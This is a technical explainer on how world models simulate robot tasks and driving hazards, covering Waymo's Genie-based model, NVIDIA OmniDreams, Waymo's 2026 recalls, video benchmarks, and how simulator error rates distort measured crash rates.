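Li and colleagues also tested whether the success rates of four robot policies in the generated videos matched those in simulation. They ran 240 trials in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator, 96 of which succeeded, and had the world models generate a video for each recorded sequence of actions. The trials fall into 24 groups of ten, each with one policy, one task and one level of visual difficulty. The success-rate error is the gap between a group's generated and simulated success rates, averaged over the groups.

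| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Success-rate error (percentage points) | 12.9 | 7.1 |
| Failed trials shown as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successful trials shown as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |

The cut from 12.9 to 7.1 points compares two different models, so it does not measure the effect of counterfactual training alone. DreamTrue also represents actions differently, and its training data include RoboTwin recordings. Li and colleagues do not report DreamTrue's success-rate error before counterfactual training.

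DreamTrue showed 97 successes, almost the true 96, because its 12 false successes and 11 false failures nearly cancelled out. It showed 8% of failed trials as successes, compared with 18% for Ctrl-World.

Ctrl-World's 18% is far below its score on the physical arm. The versions, the scoring and the failures all differed. When a policy misses an object by a wide margin, the failure is obvious, but a slightly weak grip looks almost the same as a good one. An optimism figure therefore depends on both the model and the failures the testers choose.

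A plausible video can still show the wrong outcome. If a gripper closes a little too loosely on a cup that would slip in reality, a video of a clean lift has no visible defect, as with the milk carton video. DreamTrue's training penalises videos in which a cup rises without contact, but it gives no direct signal about whether a grip that looks sound would hold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reward a physically wrong interaction when the cameras have a limited view.

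### Which failures help, and where the repair failed

Robot developers could also train on failures that occur when a policy attempts the task normally. Xu and colleagues compared training on 140 of these failures with training on 140 failures from their altered demonstrations, keeping the successful runs and the amount of training the same. They measured the value gap, the average value given to successful actions minus the average given to failing ones.

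| Training data | Failures predicted to succeed | Value gap |
|---|---|---|
| Official data only | 79.3% | 0.003 |
| Plus 140 policy failures | 66.9% | 0.014 |
| Plus 140 altered demonstrations that failed | 46.9% | 0.124 |

The policy failures lowered optimism by 12 points but barely improved the model's ability to distinguish success from failure, since the values of successful actions fell almost as much. Altered demonstrations probably help more because each one shares its opening actions with a success, so the data show the effect of the later actions. None of the policy failures began with exactly the same action as its successful counterpart. Policy failures were also scarce, with 238 in 8,000 attempts, and more than 60% of them came from two of the ten tasks.

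However, the test favours the altered demonstrations, because all 484 test failures were made the same way as those demonstrations. Predicting how a new policy will fail requires a test on that policy's own failures, which this comparison doesn't include. The evidence supports altered demonstrations as the more efficient training data for errors that developers can anticipate.

The repair did not reliably extend beyond those errors. Xu and colleagues left one kind of alteration out of training at a time and measured optimism on the omitted kind. It fell for early release and weak grips. For tilted wrists, it rose from 58% to 70% in one group of failures and fell slightly in the other. For shaking arms, it did not change in the larger of the two groups. Training on LIBERO-Goal helped on the Spatial and Object suites but not on LIBERO-10. On the physical arm, repairing a model on the cup task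 did not improve its predictions of failure when the arm tried to pick up a cube, but training on failed cube grasps did.

Training that improves prediction can also worsen control when the same network chooses the robot's actions. Xu and colleagues trained Cosmos Policy on altered grasps for 5,000 steps in RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks. Afterward it opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28. Adding altered drawer and door runs to the training data raised that to 25, and raised the AUROC for detecting failures on those tasks from 0.67 to 0.84. That training set was also larger, so part of the gain may come from the amount of data.

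## Can a world model produce hazards that no fleet has recorded?

Developers can add crashes and failed grasps to a model's training data only if someone has recorded or simulated them. Some hazards, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road, are so rare that a company's cars may never have encountered one. Developers hope to cover these by adapting a model trained on general video, which shows many things that driving recordings lack, to driving.

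### Elephants, floods and tornadoes

The best-known example is the Waymo World Model, which Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced in February 2026. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates photorealistic environments a user can move through. Waymo argues that most driving simulators built on world models learn only from a company's own road recordings, which limits them to situations its cars have encountered. Genie 3, however, was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data in the form its sensors record, alongside camera images.

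Engineers control the model in three ways. They can change the car's driving actions, for example to find out whether a car that gave way in a recorded drive could safely have gone ahead. They can edit the scene layout, meaning the roads, traffic lights and behaviour of other road users. They can use text to describe the weather, the time of day or an entirely invented scene. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place.

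The published clips show a tornado, a raging fire and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. In others, the car meets an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume and a car-sized tumbleweed. Some scenes are less exotic, such as a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

General video is likely to help with such images. An elephant on a suburban street is a new combination of familiar things, and Kang and colleagues' models, trained on simple shapes, handled new combinations better as the models got larger. In Hansen and Wang's tests, varied video also helped with unfamiliar scenes.

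However, training on general video does not guarantee realistic events. Vista and GEM both started from a general video generator and still generated safe endings for most real crashes.

### What Waymo published

Waymo's evidence consists of clips and a few interactive views of generated lidar data. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The announcement has no figures for how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar, how accurately the car follows a commanded path, or how often a real crash also ends as a crash in the model. Waymo mentions billions of miles of virtual driving but doesn't say how many were in the new model.

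The company also acknowledges that long scenes are harder to compute and to keep stable. It built a more efficient version of the model for these scenes and shows several long runs at four times normal speed, which makes it harder to spot the gradual changes in objects and background that affect other driving models.

Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* reports that Waymo, when asked about accuracy, said its internal benchmarks show the highest level of realism to date. Its competitor Waabi claims a "realism score" of 99.7% and uses paired tests, which compare how its driving software behaves in the real world and in simulation. Both claims come from the developers.

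A paired test also needs a real drive to compare with the simulated one, and nobody has a real drive for most of the hazards in Waymo's clips. A developer could stage some of these hazards, for example by pulling a full-size dummy animal across a test track, but couldn't stage a tornado.

Google has since released Genie 4, a successor to Genie 3. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* reports that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, and that Google DeepMind claims it simulates collisions and aerodynamics accurately. A driving simulator built on Genie 4 would still need its own tests, because further training on driving data can change what a model generates.

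### An animal without a box

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* is more informative about unusual objects because it reports an approach that failed as well as one that worked. The simple approach, pasting an animal into the first frame and letting the model generate the rest of the video, often led to visual errors and inconsistent motion.

The cause is a conflict between two of the model's inputs. Besides images, OmniDreams receives a map of the scene for every frame, with lane lines and boxes marking road users. The pasted animal appears in the first frame but has no box, so the map shows an empty road where the image shows an animal. In the training data, NVIDIA's software had drawn boxes around the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists it detected. The model could therefore learn that a moving object nearly always has a box, and treat a missing box as evidence that nothing is there.

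NVIDIA's solution was the variant that often receives no boxes for moving objects. During training, NVIDIA randomly removed these boxes but kept those for static objects, such as parked vehicles. Many training clips therefore showed a car driving where the map showed nothing. To predict such a clip, the model had to infer the car's position and motion from the first frame, the recent frames and the surroundings. A missing box was no longer strong evidence of an empty road, so an animal pasted into the first frame could persist and move.

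NVIDIA shows sample clips but gives no counts, so it's unclear how often an inserted animal stays in the scene for a full 20-second run. The new version may also follow boxes less accurately in ordinary traffic because it relies on them less, but NVIDIA gives no measurements of this.

The animal also causes problems in a closed-loop test. AlpaSim, the simulator around OmniDreams, keeps its own record of where road users are, and an animal without a box is missing from that record. A collision check based on recorded positions would therefore miss a collision with the animal, and simulated drivers that rely on the same record would not react to it.

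NVIDIA tested OmniDreams against a reconstruction simulator in 501 recorded scenes, and both ranked four driving policies in the same order by their rate of collisions and road departures. The test counted only incidents within 4 metres of the recorded route. It supports using OmniDreams to compare policies in scenes close to those recordings, but it did not cover inserted animals.

### Appearance, behaviour and frequency

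Published clips mainly show that a world model can depict a hazard. They provide much less evidence about whether the hazard behaves realistically or how likely it is. Even the evidence about appearance is incomplete for lidar. Genie 3's training on general video gave the model many examples of what floods and elephants look like to a camera, but ordinary video contains no laser measurements. Still water often reflects laser pulses away from the sensor, so a real flooded road can leave gaps in the lidar data. If the model fills those gaps with a flat surface, the driving software faces a different detection problem from the one on the road.

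Snow is a good example of why behaviour needs a separate check. In OmniDreams, a text prompt can change the weather in the images, while a separate program calculates how the car moves. If the tester adds snow but leaves the tyre grip unchanged, the car brakes as if the road were dry. At 40 miles per hour, or 17.9 metres per second, a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared stops in

17.9² / (2 × 5) = 32 metres.

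If snow cuts the braking to 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 80 metres to stop. A policy that starts braking 50 metres from a stationary truck would stop with 18 metres to spare in the simulation, but would hit the truck at about 11 metres per second (39 km/h) on the real road.

Animal behaviour is harder to check. An elephant that stands still mostly tests whether the driving software recognises an obstacle and stops for it. The world model predicts whether the elephant would charge, turn or step aside as the car approaches from what it learned in other videos, few of which show a car driving towards an elephant.

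Generated clips also don't show how often a hazard occurs. A developer who generates 1,000 clips of tornadoes and 1,000 of broken-down trucks still has to use real-world data to estimate which its cars will meet more often.

### Hazards that nobody thinks of

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of AI in physical machines, told Axios that even the best simulators can't anticipate every random hazard. He also thinks that relying on synthetic data creates risks that developers don't fully understand, and he asked where the ground truth is when "you have AI talking to AI."

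Waymo's controls illustrate his objection. An engineer who wants an elephant in a scene has to think of one and type the word. The engineer can also vary a scene at random, but the variations still depend on the choice of scene and on the model's training videos. A world model therefore extends testing from hazards that a fleet has recorded to hazards that engineers can imagine, but given his objection, no one can claim that such testing is complete.

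Testing on generated hazards may still be useful. Waymo argues that its software can practise rare situations long before it meets them on public roads. If the software drives into a generated obstacle, engineers can investigate whether the software or the image was at fault, as the Gemini Robotics Team did with its props.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is more critical. She told Axios that only testing can show whether a world model is good enough, and that companies do too little of it. She objects most strongly to using simulated data both to build and to validate world models, and predicts that this will lead to deaths. Raquel Urtasun, Waabi's chief executive, partly agrees. She thinks developers should have to prove that a simulator is realistic before regulators rely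 on simulated driving tests.

Waymo responded that, over 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars had ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. That figure comes from the company's own peer-reviewed research. It measures the whole driving system, so it can't show how much the world model contributed. It also mostly reflects ordinary driving, so it is weak evidence of how the cars would handle a tornado.

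### Floods and roadworks in 2026

Waymo's cars also had trouble with more familiar hazards in 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt.

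Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software, all of which it owns. On the day of the incident, it temporarily restricted when and where the cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes. NHTSA asked the company to describe the final remedy once it had one.

The second recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents:

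- **Phoenix, April.** In six events, five of them on the same day, cars failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them into planned construction zones.
- **San Francisco Bay Area, 18 May.** Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

Waymo restricted freeway driving and began updating its software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be inside one. All the driverless cars had it by 29 June.

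A similar problem returned in the autumn. California barred Waymo from its freeways after more cars entered construction zones, and Waymo then stopped freeway service across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. On 19 November, Waymo filed two further recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from that problem and was still working on a remedy. The other recall followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed a police officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that 4,488 vehicles were recalled.

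The recall filings on floods and construction zones describe faults in Waymo's driving software and don't mention simulation. They therefore don't show a fault in the Waymo World Model, whether Waymo had tested these situations in it, or what the results were. The Chinese column 具身研习社 (2026), in *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？*, also warns against blaming the world model. It explains that a car can enter a construction zone because it misses a sign or ranks the risks wrongly, and that familiar hazards can combine with speed, traffic and temporary signs in new ways.

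The column suggests using world models to learn more from each real failure. Developers could recreate one construction-zone incident with different speeds, cone positions and neighbouring cars, then test the updated software on every version. They would also need to check that the update had not made the car too cautious elsewhere, since safety training that improves driving in some situations can worsen it in others.

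For floods, such a test would also depend on what the model generates after the car enters the water. The car in April detected the water and drove in slowly. If a model has not learned what deep water does to a car, it could show the car driving out the other side, and the test would record a safe drive. Waymo had published its clip of a flooded cul-de-sac two months earlier, but a convincing image of standing water doesn't show whether the model can simulate a car being swept away.

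## Do current benchmarks detect physical errors?

Benchmarks for generated driving video detect many visible faults, but a model can score well on most of them and still make a pedestrian vanish just before an impact. Most of these benchmarks use clips of ordinary driving and average the results. On some metrics, a generated car that implausibly avoids a crash scores higher than one that crashes when it should.

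Researchers score generated video in four main ways:

- They compare statistics of many generated videos with statistics of many real ones.
- They ask people, or AI models that interpret images, whether a video is plausible.
- They compare a video with a recording of what really happened after the same opening frames.
- They measure quantities such as speed, distance and the path of the camera.

### Why a missing pedestrian barely changes the Fréchet Video Distance

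The usual way to compare sets of videos is the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which NVIDIA used to track drift in OmniDreams. If the recognition network described each clip by a single number, or feature, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the formula for real clips (r) and generated ones (g) would reduce to

FVD = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)².

Suppose σ_r is 10 and the model deletes a pedestrian from one clip in 100, which shifts the feature by 10 in that clip. The mean moves by only 0.1 and the standard deviation by 0.05, so the FVD is about 0.012. If the model instead keeps every pedestrian but blurs all the clips slightly, shifting the feature by 1 in each, the FVD is 1, about 80 times as high. A developer who wants a lower FVD therefore has much more to gain from sharpening images than from keeping pedestrians in the scene.

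FVD also doesn't measure whether each video's ending fits its beginning. A model could generate crashes in safe scenes and safe endings in scenes that ended in a crash, and its videos might still contain the right number of crashes and get a low FVD. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that distances such as FVD have no reference for each situation. FVD also doesn't measure whether the generated car obeys its commands. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) compared the driving models Vista and Epona and found that the one with better visual quality followed actions less well.

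*DrivingGen* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) scored 14 models on 400 scenes, half from internet videos and half from driving datasets. The table shows the scores of seven of these models on the internet scenes.

| Model | FVD (lower is better) | Clips in which a road user vanishes without cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 524 | 13% |
| Wan2.2 | 609 | 9% |
| CogVideoX | 621 | 23% |
| Vista | 676 | 18% |
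| Kling 2.1 | 693 | 6% |
| GEM | 770 | 22% |
| VaViM | 1,447 | 2% |

CogVideoX had the third-best FVD of the 14 models but the most clips with a vanishing road user. VaViM had the worst FVD and the fewest such clips. It may have had so few because its car barely moves, and vehicles have little chance to vanish from a scene that hardly changes. VaViM's poor result on a score that penalises near-static paths supports this explanation.

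Across all 14 models, the rank correlation between a good FVD and few disappearances is about −0.4 on the internet scenes and 0.1 on the others. With so few models, neither figure differs clearly from zero, so a developer can't use FVD to predict how often road users will vanish. FVD values also aren't comparable across test sets, and Vista's is 676 on the internet scenes and 393 on the others.

### People and AI models as judges

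Human judges can spot errors that an average over a whole set of videos hides. *WorldModelBench* uses crowd-sourced labels to score general video generators on physics and on how well they follow instructions. It covers errors such as an object growing or shrinking for no reason, which violates conservation of mass.

Human judgement is slow, however. The ratings for WorldLens, a driving benchmark described below, took more than 930 hours. Many teams therefore use an AI model as the judge instead.

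Zhou and colleagues looked for vanishing road users with a program that tracks each one it detects in the first frame. When one disappears, Cosmos-Reason1, a model that interprets images, receives the first and last frames in which the road user is visible and the first frame without it. The model then labels the disappearance natural, as when a lorry hides a car, or unnatural.

This check should catch a car that vanishes from an open road. It would miss a cyclist who rides behind a van and never comes out, because the disappearance itself looks natural. It would also miss a pedestrian who steps into view after the first frame and then vanishes. Zhou and colleagues compared six of their scores, not including the disappearance check, with human preferences and report a close match for all but the scores based on the car's path.

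Reported agreement between automatic judges and people is fairly high on average but uneven. For example, MiraBench's judge missed most of one generator's optimistic robot videos.

A judge that is right 90% of the time is of limited use when errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 videos contain a serious error, and the judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the sound videos. It flags 9 faulty videos and 99 sound ones, so only one flag in twelve is correct. A developer could still use such a judge to choose videos for people to check, but not to estimate how often a rare error occurs.

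### Comparing a video with what really happened

Some errors can be detected only by comparing a generated video with the real outcome. A researcher can film a ball rolling down a ramp, give a model the opening frames and compare the rest of its video with the recording. This works well for the ball because the same start always gives nearly the same result. Traffic is less predictable, so if the driver ahead braked in the recording but not in the generated video, the model may have made an error or may have shown an equally plausible outcome.

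Liu and colleagues deal with this by generating many futures for each scene. They gave eleven models up to two seconds of video from each of 200 scenes in Argoverse 2, a dataset of real drives. Every model generated 16 continuations of each scene, for a total of 35,200 videos. A program then measured quantities such as the gap to the vehicle ahead after four seconds and the sideways position of a vehicle cutting in. It measured the real video in the same way, after passing it through the model's compression network so that the real and generated videos had the same image defects.

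Each scene has 17 values for a quantity, one real and 16 generated. If the model generates each future as often as it would really happen, the real value is equally likely to take any of the 17 places when the values are sorted, so it should be the lowest or highest in 2/17 (11.8%) of cases. This holds even though nobody knows the true odds in any single scene.

| Model | Real outcome outside all 16 generated futures | Spread ratio |
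|---|---|---|
| Correct odds | 11.8% | 1.00 |
| Orbis 2 | 28.0% | 0.76 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 29.5% | 0.70 |
| Wan2.1-VACE | 40.6% | 0.66 |
| Epona | 49.5% | 0.57 |
| LTX-2.5 | 50.2% | 0.50 |
| Vista | 51.2% | 0.49 |
| DriveLaW-Video | 61.2% | 0.42 |

The spread ratio is the average distance between two generated futures divided by the average distance from a generated future to the real one. All eleven models underestimated the range of possible futures. In one scene, which Liu and colleagues chose to show this failure, the vehicle ahead braked in reality but in none of the 16 futures from Orbis 2, the best model in the test. A policy tested only on those 16 futures would not have had to react to the braking.

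A model that ignored the scene and drew its gaps at random from all similar scenes would pass the rank test. Liu and colleagues therefore also checked whether each model predicted better than such random draws. Nine did, but Vista and VaViM did not. Vista received only one frame, which contains no information about speed, so its input format explains part of its poor result.

The results may also overstate the errors that would occur in closed-loop testing. The models had to predict the ego vehicle's motion, where the largest errors occurred. In a closed-loop test, the policy supplies that motion, but the model must still predict whether the driver ahead will brake.

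### Measuring motion

Measured quantities give a more direct check of mechanics. *ACT-Bench* (Arai, Ishihara and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the car in a generated video follows a commanded path. It pairs short clips from nuScenes with 2,286 commanded paths, such as stopping or curving to the left, and a network then identifies the manoeuvre in each generated video. Vista's videos matched the command in 31% of cases, and those of Terra, the team's own model, in 44%. The network was 94% accurate on real clips, so most of the mismatches are probably the models' errors, although the network may be less reliable on generated video.

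A car can follow the right path and still break the laws of mechanics, for example by braking too hard for a wet road. The friction coefficient *μ* of the road limits a car's acceleration to about *μg*, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. On a slippery surface with a *μ* of 0.2, a car can't brake harder than about 2 metres per second squared.

*VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models respect this limit. It uses CARLA for the images and CarSim, a detailed simulator of vehicle mechanics, for the motion. Its 10,080 configurations combine five vehicles, four road surfaces, three manoeuvres including emergency braking, and several speeds, places and light conditions. The camera is fixed to the vehicle, so a program can estimate the vehicle's motion from a generated video and compare it with the simulated motion.

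Two models show why a single measure isn't enough. Epona's stops and turns changed in the right order as conditions changed, but its car stayed within the grip limit in only 39% of the frames that Wang and colleagues checked. CogVideoX's car stayed within the limit most often of any model, in 74% of frames, but the model ranked sixth for overall dynamics, which include the response to changes in speed and friction. The car in the original simulated videos stayed within the limit in 90% of frames, so some apparent violations are measurement errors.

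DrivingWorld had the best overall motion score but ranked ninth of 12 on the visual scores. The two rankings are practically unrelated (rank correlation of about 0.06). The motion score agreed well with the ratings of 50 people (r = 0.86).

DrivingWorld had an advantage, however, because the driving models received the vehicle's path or positions, while the general models received only an image and a written description. All the models but one also had further training on VehDyn's own clips. The path alone didn't guarantee a good result, since Vista and Epona also received it and finished eighth and eleventh.

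### WorldLens: 24 scores and no overall winner

*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), the broadest of these benchmarks, defines 24 scores in five groups. *Is Your Driving World Model an All-Around Player?* (Kong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also summarises them.

| Group | Number of scores | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 8 | Realism of vehicles and pedestrians, stability over time, agreement between cameras, FVD |
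| Reconstruction | 4 | Whether a program can rebuild a consistent 3D scene from the video and show it from new viewpoints |
| Action-following | 4 | How driving software performs in the generated world |
| Downstream tasks | 4 | Whether detection, tracking, mapping and occupancy software trained on real data works on the video |
| Human preference | 4 | Ratings from 1 to 10 for realism, physical plausibility, consistency and safe behaviour |

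All six models in the main comparison have results on the 16 scores for generation, reconstruction and downstream tasks. DiST-4D was best on eight, OpenDWM on four, DriveDreamer-2 on three and DreamForge on one, while MagicDrive and X-Scene led on none. DiST-4D and DriveDreamer-2 had some real frames as input, which probably helped them.

OpenDWM generated the most realistic vehicles and pedestrians overall, but its video was less useful to other software than DiST-4D's. A standard detector scored 22% on OpenDWM's video, 33% on DiST-4D's, and 45% on real video.

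Averaging can also hide a result that matters for safety. The score for realistic objects combines vehicles and pedestrians, and the published figures imply that pedestrians make up only about a tenth of it. OpenDWM comes first with 36.3, ahead of DreamForge with 32.0, but on pedestrians alone DreamForge scores 77 and OpenDWM 57. If both classes counted equally, DreamForge would lead by about 52 to 45.

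Ten people in two groups scored videos from four of the models. They rated each video alongside three views showing outlines, depth and 3D boxes. Every model averaged between 2 and 3 on each scale. Liang and colleagues used the 26,808 ratings to train an automatic judge. Kong and colleagues report that the judge agrees closely with people on videos from a generator it had not been trained on, but they support this with examples and give no correlation.

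In the closed-loop test, driving software completed only 7% to 14% of its routes inside the generated worlds and often collided or left the road. In an open-loop test, where the software's choices did not change the scene, the same worlds scored 71% to 79%. Kong and colleagues conclude that the worlds lack the physical and causal consistency that driving requires.

That may well be true, but the test doesn't establish how much of the failure is due to the world models. A poor driving policy would crash even in a perfect simulator, and the results don't show how the same software performs on the same routes in a trusted simulator. Only MagicDrive and DreamForge appear in both this test and the main comparison, so the other four models in that comparison have no route results.

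### Have newer models scored better?

Picture quality has improved faster than physical accuracy. On DrivingGen's internet scenes, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2 had an FVD 36% lower than its predecessor's, but the share of clips in which a road user vanished rose slightly, from 12% to 13%. On scenes from driving datasets, that share fell from 20% to 10%.

Results for 2026 models are similarly mixed. Two of them, Orbis 2 and Cosmos3-Nano, did best in DriveOddsBench and missed the real outcome far less often than Vista, from 2024. However, Liu and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its specialisation in driving predicted how close it came to the real odds. In VehDyn, Cosmos3-Nano came second after further training, but without that training it ranked just behind GEM, a driving model from 2025.

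### The seconds before a crash

The strongest objection to these benchmarks is that average scores over ordinary clips are a poor measure of how a model handles the few seconds before a crash. If 4 of 400 clips are dangerous and a model fails all four, its average falls by at most one percentage point. In the Wisconsin accident test, the neutral world model and Vista produced similar-quality images of routine driving, but the neutral model generated far more of the real collisions.

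Some scores would also mark down a correct crash. DrivingGen rates how steady a car's speed *v* is with

S = exp(−standard deviation of v / mean of v).

A car that holds 15 metres per second scores 1. If the car hits a wall halfway through the clip and stops, the mean and standard deviation of its speed are both 7.5, so it scores exp(−1) = 0.37. A model that replaces the crash with smooth driving therefore scores higher. VehDyn includes this score among its visual measures, and five of the 12 models beat the original videos on it.

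WorldLens has a similar problem. Its raters give low marks on safe behaviour when a video shows a sudden collision, so a video that accurately showed a real collision would lose marks.

The path measurement can also miss a crash. When Zhou and colleagues' program loses track of the camera, it extends the path at the last known speed. This sensibly keeps the worst videos in the benchmark, since excluding them would inflate weak models' scores. But the program may well lose track at a violent impact, and the recovered path would then continue through the obstacle.

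Scores on ordinary clips can still rule a model out. If a simulated car ignores its commands on an empty road, the model isn't worth testing on dangerous scenes. But a good score on ordinary clips doesn't show that the model handles dangerous scenes correctly, and few benchmarks include such scenes.

| Benchmark | Dangerous scenes |
|---|---|
| ACT-Bench | Almost none, since the team removed clips in which objects ahead could affect the result |
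| WorldLens | Mostly ordinary driving, though the driving software can crash in the closed-loop test |
| DrivingGen | Some floods, sandstorms and sudden cut-ins |
| VehDyn | Emergency braking on four road surfaces, without other traffic |
| DriveOddsBench | 65 scenes with a braking or stopped vehicle ahead and 59 with a possible cut-in, all from recorded drives |
| CrashTwin | Collisions between two other vehicles |

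DriveOddsBench comes closest to testing the moments before a crash in real traffic, but it isn't designed to measure very rare outcomes. It samples 16 futures per scene, so even a perfect model would show a 1%-probability outcome in only about 15% of scenes (1 − 0.99¹⁶). CrashTwin is the only one of the six built from collisions, but Chen and colleagues left out crashes involving the camera car. The Wisconsin test covers those crashes but records only whether a collision appears, not whether the cars move correctly afterward.

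## How do simulator errors make a policy look safer than it is?

Benchmarks score videos, but a developer who tests a policy in a world model mostly wants one number, the share of runs that end in a crash. Two error rates determine how far that number is from the truth: collision recall, *R*, and the false collision rate, *F*. If a policy would really crash in a share *p* of its runs, the model shows crashes in a share

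m = R·p + F·(1 − p).

Here *R·p* covers the real crashes that the model reproduces, and *F·(1 − p)* covers the safe runs that it turns into crashes.

### Two policies in a flawed simulator

When started half a second before a real collision, Vista generated a collision in only 9% of scenes. Suppose policy A would crash in 2 of 1,000 runs and policy B in 10. If Vista reproduced only 9% of those crashes and generated no false ones, it would show 0.18 crashes per 1,000 runs for A and 0.9 for B, making both look about eleven times safer than they are. B would still look five times as dangerous as A, so a developer could pick the safer policy but would greatly underestimate the risk of putting either one on public roads.

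| Simulator | A's crashes per 1,000 runs | B's crashes per 1,000 runs | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 2 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Recall 9%, no false collisions | 0.18 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| Recall 9%, false collision rate 2% | 20.1 | 20.7 | 1.03 |
| Recall 86%, false collision rate 2% | 21.7 | 28.4 | 1.31 |
| Recall 86%, false collision rate 0.05% | 2.2 | 9.1 | 4.1 |

A false collision rate of 2% adds about 20 false crashes to each policy's total, far more than the real ones. Both policies look more dangerous than they are, but B seems only 3% worse than A. Better recall doesn't solve this, since B still looks only 31% worse with the 86% recall of the Wisconsin researchers' neutral model. The comparison becomes useful again when the false collision rate falls well below the crash rates the developer wants to compare.

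Rearranging the formula shows why:

m = F + (R − F)·p.

In simulation, the difference in crash rates between two policies is multiplied by *R − F*, where *R* is the simulator's recall and *F* is its false collision rate. With a recall of 9% and a false collision rate of 2%, policy B's eight extra crashes per 1,000 runs become 0.56, before accounting for random variation. If *R* and *F* are equal, the difference disappears.

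A developer who knew both rates exactly could undo the errors by solving for *p*:

p = (m − F) / (R − F).

A small error in *F* can make the corrected crash rate badly wrong. If the developer believes the false collision rate is 2% when it is really 2.1%, the correction gives 16 crashes per 1,000 runs for policy A instead of 2. Few developers could measure *F* that precisely. A test on 100 ordinary clips, like the Wisconsin one, can't reliably distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 1%.

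Longer runs are also more likely to contain a false crash. The Wisconsin clips last about four seconds, so a 20-second run is about five clips long. If the model produces a false crash in 1% of clips, and clips are independent, then 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% of 20-second runs contain at least one.

Simulator errors matter much less in robot tests than in driving tests because robots fail often. In the *DreamTrue* comparison, the robot world model Ctrl-World reproduced 82% of failures and turned 14% of successes into failures. At these error rates, two policies that fail 40% and 80% of the time in reality would appear to fail about 41% and 68% of the time. The simulated gap is smaller than the real one, but it is still clear which policy fails more often.

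### When the worse policy comes out ahead

So far the model has had the same recall for both policies, but recall can differ because policies crash in different ways. Suppose that A's crashes are mostly slow collisions with parked cars, and the model reproduces 80% of them. B's are mostly collisions with crossing vans, which the model tends to remove, so it reproduces only 20%. If the model adds no false collisions, the simulator shows 1.6 crashes per 1,000 runs for A and 2.0 for B. B's crash rate then looks only 1.25 times A's, when it is really five times A's.

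If A really crashed 4 times in 1,000 runs instead of 2, the simulator would show 3.2 crashes for A and 2.0 for B. B would look safer, although it really crashes two and a half times as often as A. If the simulator produces no false collisions, the ranking reverses whenever the ratio of the two recalls, here 4, is larger than the ratio of the true crash rates, here 2.5.

The same problem can make a harmful update look like an improvement. Suppose the old version of a policy crashes 10 times in 1,000 runs, all of a kind that the model reproduces 80% of the time, so the simulator shows 8 crashes. The new version cuts these crashes to 5 but adds 8 of a kind that the model reproduces only 20% of the time. The true total rises 30%, from 10 to 13, while the simulated total falls 30%, from 8 to 5.6.

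A policy is more likely to look safer than it is when developers test it repeatedly in one simulator. They fix the faults that the simulator reveals, so after several rounds the remaining crashes tend to be ones it misses. The simulator may detect a much smaller share of crashes for the latest version than for the version on which developers first measured its recall.

### Comparisons with another simulator, road tests and real robots

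To find such errors, developers have to compare simulated results with an outside reference, ideally results from the same policies on real roads or real robots. They often summarise the comparison with a correlation, which is 1 or −1 when the simulated and real results lie on a straight line.

A high correlation supports the ranking of policies but gives little information about their crash rates. In the rearranged formula, *m* is a straight-line function of *p*. If every policy has the same recall *R* and false collision rate *F*, the correlation is perfect apart from chance, even when *R* is 9% and *F* is 2%.

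Four driving policies ranked in the same order in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* as in NuRec, the NVIDIA reconstruction simulator used as the reference. NVIDIA argues that NuRec is close to reality near the recorded route, and calls the matching order direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful stand-in for the real world. This is a fair argument about the images, but NVIDIA changed only the source of the images and kept the same traffic and vehicle physics. If the simulated traffic behaves unrealistically, both simulators contain the same error and the comparison can't detect it.

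The choice of policies also made the ranking easier to reproduce. Three of the four were versions of one policy, Alpamayo 1.5, with four, two and one cameras. To rank these correctly, a simulator only has to show that the policy drives worse with fewer cameras. NVIDIA built the fourth policy, which came first in both simulators, from OmniDreams itself.

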